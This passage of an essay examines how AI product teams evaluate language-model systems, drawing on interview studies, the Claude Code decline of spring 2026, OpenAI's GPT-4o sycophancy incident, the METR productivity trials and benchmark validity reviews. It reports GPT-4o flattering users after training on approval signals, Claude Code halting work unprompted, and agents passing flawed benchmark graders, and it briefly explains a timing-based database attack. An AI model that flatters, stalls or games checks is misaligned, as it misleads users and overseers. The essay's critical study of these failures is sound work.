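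Every Microsoft team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed also released new features in stages, usually to colleagues first, as a form of dogfooding, and then to wider groups. One engineer recalled that an early version released to the first group was "pretty buggy".

Interviews by Pan and colleagues help explain why so many teams stop there. Compilers and existing tests can check a coding agent's work within minutes, but a team may learn that its AI insurance agent made a mistake only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set because no public data existed in their field. A company that set up voice agents for business clients found that each client had its own tools and dialogue, so a test built for one client would not suit the next.

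Some teams combined human reviewers with LLM judges. In at least two of the 20 cases, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, the team would miss any answers that the judge had misjudged with high confidence.

AI teams often have nobody whose main job is evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on companies' real tasks, includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products. At 19 of them (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task, and seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria. Researchers introducing a benchmark have an interest in finding such gaps, but the figures fit what van der Maden and colleagues heard. One of their participants described her evaluation work as "95% communication".

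### The results-actionability gap

Some teams have evaluation scores but can't use them. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the *results-actionability gap*, and 17 of their 19 participants described it in some form. This resembles Steve's complaint that teams build evals and then ignore them, but the interviews suggest that many teams would like to act on their scores and don't know how.

One participant, P15, who worked on case management software at a large organisation, called a meeting to settle what her colleagues meant by evaluation and discovered that they were "talking about completely different things". They eventually agreed to measure *groundedness*, which is whether the documents a customer has provided support the system's answer. They chose it because product managers could understand it and people were "rejecting [it] the least", not because it was the best measure of quality.

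P15 then asked her colleagues what they would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. She concluded that they were collecting data without a plan and might ignore results they didn't like.

Her team had two problems, which need different remedies. One was finding out why an answer was ungrounded. An answer gets the same score whether the system retrieved the wrong document, the prompt failed to tell the model to stay within the documents, or the model ignored a clear instruction. Another participant described a system that failed because of a combination of six things, so the team needed a separate set of tests to find the cause. A third complained that he couldn't tell from a score of 4.6 out of ten what to change.

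Comments from users can be just as hard to trace to a cause. A team building a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this themselves and accepted that they had to fix it. But they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, shorten the replies, create a new persona or reorder the questions.

Reading individual failures can give a team a cause to investigate as well as a number. P15's colleagues could take 20 ungrounded answers and check which passages the system retrieved for each. If the right passage was missing for 15 of the answers, they should start with retrieval. If it was usually there, they should look at the prompt or the model. Husain and Shankar recommend this kind of error analysis.

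The other problem was that nobody had decided what a bad score would mean for the product. A team can hold back a release without knowing why the system fails. P15's colleagues needed a minimum score, chosen before they saw the result, and someone with the authority to enforce it. Neither requires better measurement. Another participant said that when problems come to light late in development, everyone agrees to launch and "deal with it later", and then nobody ever pays for the repair.

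The figure of 17 out of 19 covers both problems, and the researchers don't say how many participants had each, so it can't show whether teams mostly lack the technical means or the will to act.

Other findings suggest the same gap. In the survey for *AlphaEval*, 17 of the 27 companies (63%) had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product. Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), a write-up of Yaron's survey, adds that most respondents change their systems' behaviour by editing prompts. That may often be the right fix, but it is also the quickest thing to try, and a team that can't trace its failures will probably try it whether or not the prompt caused them.

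Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies, based on teams that seemed to cope better. For each part of the system, a team should write down in advance the likeliest failure, how it would notice and what it could adjust. It should keep a shared record of observations and decisions, which one participant's team said had saved weeks. It should also measure the effect of each change before making another.

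This advice is sensible, though nobody has tested whether teams that follow it build better products. Changing one thing at a time can also miss improvements in systems whose parts interact. For example, a new prompt and longer retrieved passages may help only in combination, so each would look useless when tested alone. With only 30 test cases, a team may also discard several small changes that would have added up to a real improvement.

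### A stopgap or a permanent method?

Practitioners were already reading their systems' outputs to evaluate them before ChatGPT. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text generation and surveyed 61, about half of them purely academics. In the survey, 77% said they always or often read generated texts themselves, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and choosing the system that "overall seems to be better".

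The same people also used automatic metrics, many of which scored a text by how closely its words matched a reference text. In the survey, 85% used automatic metrics always or often, but only 50% agreed that they were reliable. By comparison, 71% trusted their own reading, and 89% trusted measures based on how people used a live system. Word-matching scores have since become less common. LangChain reports little use of them for agents, while human review remains the most common method in its survey.

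Van der Maden and colleagues see teams' continued manual checking as a necessary adaptation to language models, and argue that earlier studies treated it as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. A general-purpose model has to work in settings that its makers never tested. Its outputs vary, and reasonable users may disagree about which is best. Familiar metrics don't show teams how to fix a problem, and new evaluation frameworks take time to learn. They say that people interpreting outputs notice qualities that metrics miss, so researchers should help teams do this more systematically instead of trying to replace it.

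They somewhat overstate the disagreement. They quote "in-between phase" as Zhou and colleagues' view of manual testing, but in the original an interviewee was talking about automatic metrics. Zhou and colleagues objected that people reading outputs rarely followed or reported a method, and they wanted future studies to explain how manual analysis was done. They did not ask people to stop reading outputs. The description fits Nahar and colleagues better, since they call manual judgement time-consuming and laborious and praise methods that reduce it, but they also report that LLM judges were erratic enough for teams to keep people involved.

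A practice can last without being necessary. Teams may keep reading outputs because nothing else works, or because it takes no preparation and nobody has given them time to build anything else. The participants were divided. One called vibe checks "irreplaceable", another called his team's methods "not at all scientific", and 11 of the 19 were trying to make theirs more systematic.

People are hard to replace when a team is reading outputs to find out what can go wrong, as with the law enforcement tool and the chatbot whose developers had not noticed it was patronising. But once a team knows that its assistant sometimes cites a document that doesn't exist, code can check for that fault after every change, and a person has little reason to reread the same 200 answers. Nahar and colleagues also saw teams make the mistake of using LLM judges to check the syntax of generated code, which ordinary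 software can do exactly.

Qualities such as tone or whether a joke is funny fall in between. The two views do differ here, because an LLM judge might one day match a person closely enough to replace most of the reading. Van der Maden and colleagues did their interviews in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Even with a better judge, though, someone would still need to decide what "patronising" means for a particular product and its users, and check that the judge's ratings match that definition.

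### Why common practice is weak evidence

These studies show what teams say they do, but not whether it works. Self-selection may also skew their results, because teams that have built a test set may be more willing to answer a survey about evaluation than teams that haven't. If only 30% of all teams ran offline tests, but those teams were two and a half times as likely to respond as the others, a survey would report 52%, which is LangChain's figure. More responses would not correct this bias, and nobody knows how large it is. It could also run the other way, if people who struggle with evaluation are more willing to talk about it.

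Yaron and Pan et al. each warn against reading their figures as estimates for the whole industry. Van der Maden et al. say they may have missed teams that gave up on formal evaluation. Those teams would be the most useful ones to ask whether formal evaluation is worth the trouble.

Pan and colleagues limited their main analysis to agents in production or pilots because they wanted to know how working systems are built, so it leaves out agents that failed. Fifteen of their 20 teams reached users without a benchmark, which shows that a team can do so. But nobody knows how many abandoned agents also lacked one, so the figure can't show whether benchmarks help. Husain's claim about failed products has the opposite gap because it leaves out successful ones.

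The deployed agents also had other protections. Of 60 survey respondents with deployed agents, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could propose a repair to a live system but an engineer had to make it. These products may have done well without much testing because they could do little damage.

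Self-reports are also limited as evidence, since people may describe the process they intended to follow, and their satisfaction with a method doesn't show how well it works. Among the Microsoft respondents, 47.3% had tried LLM judges and found them at least somewhat useful, while 3.3% had tried them and did not find them useful. Yet 65.6% agreed that evaluations by language models were unreliable. These findings are compatible, because an unreliable judge can still save an engineer some reading. Nahar and colleagues say they did not rigorously test how well any of the methods worked.

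Even a survey that counted each product's failures could make testing look harmful. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants said that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". If most teams follow that rule, the most heavily tested products will be those that handle diagnoses and payments, and these may well have more serious incidents than a lightly tested tool for writing slogans. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to compare teams that build similar products with similar risks, or choose at random which teams do the extra testing.

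## What product teams' own accounts and incident reports show

Companies sometimes explain how a bad change got past their tests, usually after users have complained. This information can't be obtained from surveys of how many teams run tests. The most detailed accounts concern Claude Code and ChatGPT, whose makers had many kinds of checks in place when the problems occurred.

### How Claude Code acquired its evals

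Claude Code began as an experiment in which Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, gave Claude access to his terminal. In Latent Space's 2025 podcast interview *Claude Code*, Cherny recalls that a small core team started using it every day, and Anthropic's other engineers and researchers soon followed. The chart of daily users inside the company was "vertical" for days, so Anthropic decided to let outsiders try it.

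Early on, the team had to decide how Claude should find the relevant parts of a large body of code. The first versions built an index and looked up passages related to the request. The team tried several other methods and settled on letting Claude run as many ordinary text searches as it needed. Cherny said this outperformed everything else "by a lot". When the host asked on what benchmark, he said there were some internal benchmarks, "but mostly vibes".

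Cherny was describing a large difference, so the decision didn't depend on a fine measurement, although critics of evals could readily quote him. He also had two other reasons to prefer searches to an index. An index goes out of date as the code changes, and it has to be stored somewhere an attacker might reach it. These reasons would have given the team grounds to choose searches even if both methods had worked equally well, although searches take more time and computing power. Cat Wu, the product manager, said in the same interview that Claude Code had a lot of unit tests, which check small pieces of ordinary code, but the team judged the model's behaviour mostly by feel.

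The team added evals of that behaviour later. According to Anthropic, it first tested narrow behaviours, such as whether Claude's replies were concise and whether it edited files correctly. It then tested harder ones such as over-engineering, where an agent writes a more elaborate solution than the task needs. Anthropic reports that these evals revealed problems and gave product engineers and model researchers shared targets, but it doesn't say how many problems.

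Faults still reached users. On 26 January 2026 the Claude Code team introduced one into the product's harness, the software that connects the model to a user's files and tools. The team withdrew the change two days later, according to a post by team member Thariq Shihipar on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Users there had been discussing a public test that tracked Claude Code's performance daily. A co-creator of SWE-bench warned that the test seemed to use only 50 tasks, run once a day, so much of the movement in its scores could be chance. He suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

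### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces a later, much longer decline to three separate changes.

On 4 March the team lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long Claude thinks about a task, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Evals had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but they couldn't show whether users would accept the loss in return for the speed. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The team tried making the setting easier to see and change, then restored the higher default on 7 April.

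While medium effort was still the default, Cherny defended it on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the team had evaluated the change carefully, that medium was a "sweet spot" for most users, and that users saw a notice and could switch back. One user replied that he hadn't known about the change until the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day as a result.

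Cherny may still have been right about most users. Anthropic reports that most kept the medium setting even after the team made the setting more visible. They may have been content with it, or they may rarely change settings. The people who complained may have had harder work. An A/B test could have compared how often people in each group had to redo their work, but Anthropic doesn't mention running one.

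The next fault came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Anthropic temporarily stores a processed copy of each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it with every message. That copy is gone once a session has been idle for an hour. On 26 March the team changed Claude Code to discard Claude's older reasoning at that point, leaving less to process. It was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it discard the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it forgot things and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also used up users' allowances faster, because the stored copy no longer matched the conversation.

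This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only when someone returned to a session after an hour away. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for the engineers to reproduce. One was running only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning. The second happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

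Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in these idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", than in new ones. He counted 11 of them open on his computer, as he reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's. One programmer's habits don't show what is typical, but a company can check how often its customers resume old sessions and include some in its tests.

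The last change came on 16 April with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its replies, the team added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression on the evals the team chose. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The team withdrew the line on 20 April.

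A 3% drop is easy to miss without hundreds of cases, and Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it used or how many evals it ran. When engineers run enough evals, one may fall by 3% through chance alone, though chance is less likely here because both models got worse. In any case, shorter replies were a minor benefit and the line was easy to remove, so the team had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

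The three faults affected different users at different times, so they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. It says users made the repairs possible by sending in reports or posting examples that others could reproduce.

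### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic announced these changes to how it works on Claude Code:

- More employees will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evals for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will have a trial period, a wider set of evals and a gradual release.
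- The automated code reviewer will see more of the company's code.

The rule about prompts would probably have stopped the word limit, since a broader set of evals revealed the damage once someone ran them. Using the public version would have helped less with the caching bug, which was mostly hidden there too. A test that leaves a session idle and then resumes it would check for the bug more directly. When engineers gave the code reviewer the changes that contained the bug, along with the related code, it found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that those changes were faulty, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms about sound code.

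It is hard to say how much worse Claude Code became. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of a security company whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but doesn't describe the method. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of one line of the prompt on one eval.

In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse records of 6,852 sessions from four software projects. Between early February and late March, Claude's file reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of its edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits this audit to Stella Laurenzo and finds that the symptoms it describes align closely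 with the three causes Anthropic identified.

The dates fit less well, because most of the fall in reading happened in February, before the earliest of the three changes. Cherny had pointed to another possible cause, the release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, when Claude began setting its own thinking time. The user who ran these sessions had also gone from running up to three agents at a time in February to ten or more in March, so the work may have changed along with the tool. The records are good evidence that Claude was behaving differently on these projects, but they do little to establish why.

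Half a year earlier, Anthropic had published a similar account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes faults in the systems that ran its models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices.

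Anthropic was already using benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The evals missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations" and promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on its live systems. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code rather than in those systems, so they don't show that this remedy failed. But in both years, users complained well before the company's tests detected a problem.

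By July 2026 the Claude Code team was testing more of what annoys people. Wu described its methods in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team starts with capability evals, which test whether Claude can fix a bug completely when it has a clear task and all the code. It then ranks users' complaints and works down the list, writing a behavioural eval for each. For example, users dislike it when Claude Code tells them that it's time to go to sleep, or stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether it should continue, and a test that only runs the finished code would catch neither problem.

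Employees and some early customers try new features before release, and the team encourages the customers to be brutal in their feedback. Each feature has to reach a set number of active users and a set rate of continued use before the public gets it, and every engineer knows these thresholds in advance. This testing can also correct the product manager's taste. At first Wu didn't see the point of controlling a computer session from a phone, but she changed her mind after many people told her they did it every night from the couch.

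Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a system prompt change had improved Claude's work. Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence," but said the team did a lot to avoid making that work worse.

Claude Code became popular before it had many evals, and its longest known decline in quality came after it had them. Neither fact is strong evidence for or against evals. The early version was a simple tool whose makers also used it. By 2026 the team was maintaining a far more complicated product for several models at once, and it might have had more declines without its tests.

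### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. In the later stages of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. One of the changes added a score, or reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

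OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it signalled before release |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, especially on behaviour |
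| Safety tests | High scores, though these tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers' "vibe checks" | Some testers thought that the model felt slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI therefore didn't need to watch users to discover this kind of failure.

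The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the model had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But the warning the employees describe is much more specific than a feeling that something was off.

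The update had good scores, but some testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked the new version. At the time, personality problems were not a formal reason to stop a release, and OpenAI used even its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

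Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evals and A/B tests more weight than testers' vibe checks. He was right about this update, but that doesn't mean impressions should usually take priority. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec thoroughly, so their vibe checks were more reliable than most. OpenAI also doesn't say how many earlier updates had felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. If there were many, stopping whenever a tester had doubts would have blocked a lot of good updates.

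The A/B test had a more specific weakness because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as part of the model's training and as one of the test's measures. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on that measure, and adding more users to the test would not have corrected this.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people also returned more often to the flattering version, so a measure of continued use might have favored it too. Claude Code's team also relies on continued use, but this is less risky because programmers can see whether the code works. Someone who enjoys hearing that his business idea is brilliant may not find out for months whether it is.

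OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early and announce even subtle changes. The first promise matters most because it gives testers the authority they had lacked, which better tests alone would not have done.

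Restoring the March version did not fully solve OpenAI's sycophancy problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. A team that compares each new version only with the last one can miss a large change that builds up gradually, so it helps to keep testing against an older version or a fixed standard.

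The episode also shows how a product quality fault can become a safety problem. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could encourage impulsive actions and affect users' mental health. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for all of them, and the reporters don't show that sycophancy caused each one. But the cases show why an average rating from satisfied users is the wrong measure for a product that also talks to people in distress.

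The commercial pressure continued. By October 2025 OpenAI had a safer default model, GPT-5, which some users found cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Teams that added tests at different stages

Rechat makes software that estate agents use to find listings, keep track of contacts and arrange appointments. Its assistant, Lucy, lets them do this by typing requests. Husain, who helped build Lucy's evaluation system, wrote in March 2024 that the developers had made rapid progress at first by rewriting prompts, but that Lucy stopped improving as it took on more tasks. Fixing one failure caused another. The team had little besides vibe checks to judge how well Lucy handled each task, and the prompts kept getting longer as people added examples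 and instructions for unusual cases.

The team divided Lucy's work into features and listed the situations each feature had to handle. A search for houses might match one listing, several or none, so the team wrote a request for each situation and used code to check the number of results. It also checked that Lucy never showed customers the long internal IDs of database records.

Rechat's team asked a language model to invent test cases, so it didn't have to wait for real users to supply them. The model wrote 50 instructions that an estate agent might give for adding a contact, each with a later question about the same person. If Lucy, Rechat's assistant, added the contact and the later search didn't find exactly one match, either the adding or the finding had failed. Rechat eventually had hundreds of such checks and kept revising them as users exposed new failures. People also read records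 of Lucy's conversations in a viewer the team had built, and could correct small mistakes in the answers. The team used these corrections for further training, which fixed some failures that better prompts had not.

Husain's story illustrates how tests could stop a team from going round in circles, but it is less useful as evidence of how much they helped. He includes a chart of one error becoming rarer after the team addressed it, but no overall success rate from before and after. The same project also gave the team better logs, the new viewer and a retrained model, each of which may have contributed to any improvement. Husain was also describing his own work.

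Newer models might have fixed some of Lucy's problems without evals. Husain describes bloated prompts as a symptom of those problems. Shihipar told Willison in 2026 that his team had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for the newest models, partly because its examples were limiting them. However, he added that getting the shorter prompt right had taken a number of evals.

According to Anthropic, Descript and Bolt adopted formal testing in different ways. People at Descript first graded the video-editing agent's work by hand. LLM judges later took over the grading, using criteria from the product team, and people still check the judges periodically. Descript runs one set of tests to measure quality and another to catch regressions. According to the summary of its engineers' talk at Anthropic's 2026 conference, signs of user dissatisfaction drove its later development. Bolt, whose agent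 builds apps, already had many users when it started writing evals. Within three months it had a system in which code analyses the agent's work, other agents try out the finished apps in a browser, and LLM judges assess matters such as whether the agent followed instructions.

Anthropic warns that evals get harder to build the longer a team waits, but three months is not long for a company with a popular product. Bolt's delay may have been sensible, though it may also have left users with many broken apps. Anthropic gives no figures for the quality of either company's product before or after evals, and it tells both stories in a guide that recommends them.

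### What companies choose to publish

OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update didn't mention any testers' doubts. The company disclosed them a few days later in its longer account, and the more specific warning about sycophancy became public only when employees talked to reporters. Anthropic also took some time to give a full account of Claude Code's decline. Nolan reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit.

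Even a detailed account may not settle the motive. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and saving it at their expense. A commenter quoted by InfoQ called reducing delays a "convenient excuse" for spending less on idle sessions. Anthropic told Nolan that its infrastructure was under strain but that the faults in Claude Code had specific technical causes, and it denies deliberately degrading its models. These claims are compatible, because a company under strain has more reason to try to save resources, and the attempt can introduce a bug. Outsiders can compare the dates of the changes with their own records, but they can't see why a manager approved the changes.

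The embarrassing parts of these accounts are probably the most reliable. OpenAI had nothing to gain by inventing testers whose doubts it had overruled, and Anthropic is unlikely to have made up a bug that its reviewers and tests all missed. Claims that the fixes are working deserve more caution.

Which incidents get reported is a bigger problem than whether any one account is honest. Both companies published their reports after users complained in public. Companies seldom write blog posts about bad changes that a test stops before release, because nobody outside the company encounters them. Suppose one team makes 100 harmful changes in a year and its evals stop 97 of them, while another team makes three and its evals stop none. Each team would publish three incident reports, and all six would describe a fault that had passed every test.

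Success stories have the opposite bias, since a company that spends three months building evals and sees no improvement is unlikely to appear in a vendor's guide. A company could correct for both biases by publishing how many changes its tests stopped in a year, how many of those were harmful, and how many harmful changes got through. None of these companies gives those numbers in its accounts.

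## What controlled studies show about impressions and tests

Companies choose which of their incidents and successes to publish. Researchers who run an experiment or a systematic review decide what to examine before they know the answer, which removes much of that bias. But each study addresses only one part of the dispute, such as whether developers' impressions are accurate or whether a test's score means what people think it means.

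### Can people trust their impressions?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

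Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The 19% comes from the developers' own reports of how long each task took. The researchers compared the two groups of tasks, allowing for difficulty. The developers had timed every task but still drew the wrong conclusion about the tasks as a whole. None of them did the same task with and without AI, so to judge how much time AI had saved, they had to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Someone who tries out a new prompt is in a similar position unless she also runs the old prompt on the same requests.

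The trial tested how well developers judge their own speed, not how well they judge the quality of an output. A programmer may misjudge how long a task took by 40 minutes and still see immediately that a function is wrong. The result is a good reason to doubt a team's claim that a new model has made it faster, but a much weaker reason to doubt a claim that the model's answers are bad.

The tools in that trial are now old. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer agents, 57 developers and a wider range of projects (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

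METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people choosier. The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

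The follow-up therefore changes the estimate of how much AI helps, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at judging this. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI tools had made them three times faster at their work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group. METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. They may have corrected for a known bias, or just been reluctant to give an answer their employer had taught them to distrust.

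A product team can reduce this kind of error without much equipment. It can save 20 requests, run the old and new versions on all of them, and have someone choose the better answer in each pair without knowing which version produced it. Twenty requests is still a small sample, but the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how good the old version was.

### Do people know their criteria beforehand?

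Shankar's remark on Lenny's Podcast that developers change their minds about what makes a good answer as they read outputs comes from an experiment with nine practitioners, reported in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The participants used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build graders, to check a prompt that extracts the names of entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and wrote several possible graders for each criterion. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picked the graders that agreed best with their marks.

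Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs but discover many of those criteria by grading, so their criteria change as they go. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

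One reason is that a rule in words leaves many cases undecided. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the tool to leave out the company, while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol and so matched what only one of them wanted. A third participant had to rethink the rule after seeing some outputs that kept the symbol and others that didn't, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

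The change to the proper-noun rule is more worrying. The two participants may have realised they had been too strict, or may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. The study can't show which, because the researchers supplied the task and no customer was waiting for the names. In a shop, the refund policy would often settle the question. The study also had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones.

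Drift can also spoil a comparison. If someone grades 50 answers from the old prompt, then 50 from the new one, and becomes more lenient along the way, the new prompt's scores will be inflated. Trying to be consistent doesn't solve the problem. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks.

A better method is to revise the criteria while reading a first batch of outputs, write them down, and then grade new outputs from both versions in a mixed order. Another participant told the researchers that they should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. Teams can read outputs first and still follow the advice to set a pass mark in advance, as long as they set it before the deciding test.

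### Do tests measure what they claim to?

Formal tests also have faults, and researchers have found many in published benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The review focused on *construct validity*, which is how far a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure, such as reasoning.

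Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused questions that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. They also discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

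The review mostly measures what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

Zhu and colleagues, whose do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, examined ten popular agent benchmarks for faults. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had done the task. The researchers chose well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample, so these counts aren't estimates for tests in general.

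Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker can't see the database's contents but can send it a command such as "if the password starts with A, wait five seconds" and time the website's response. A delay confirms the guess, and with enough guesses the attacker can work out the whole password. CVE-Bench's grader checked for this attack by searching the database's log for SLEEP, the command to wait. But the word appeared in the log even when an agent put it in a part of its request that the database never carried out, so agents could pass without learning anything from the database. They estimate that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

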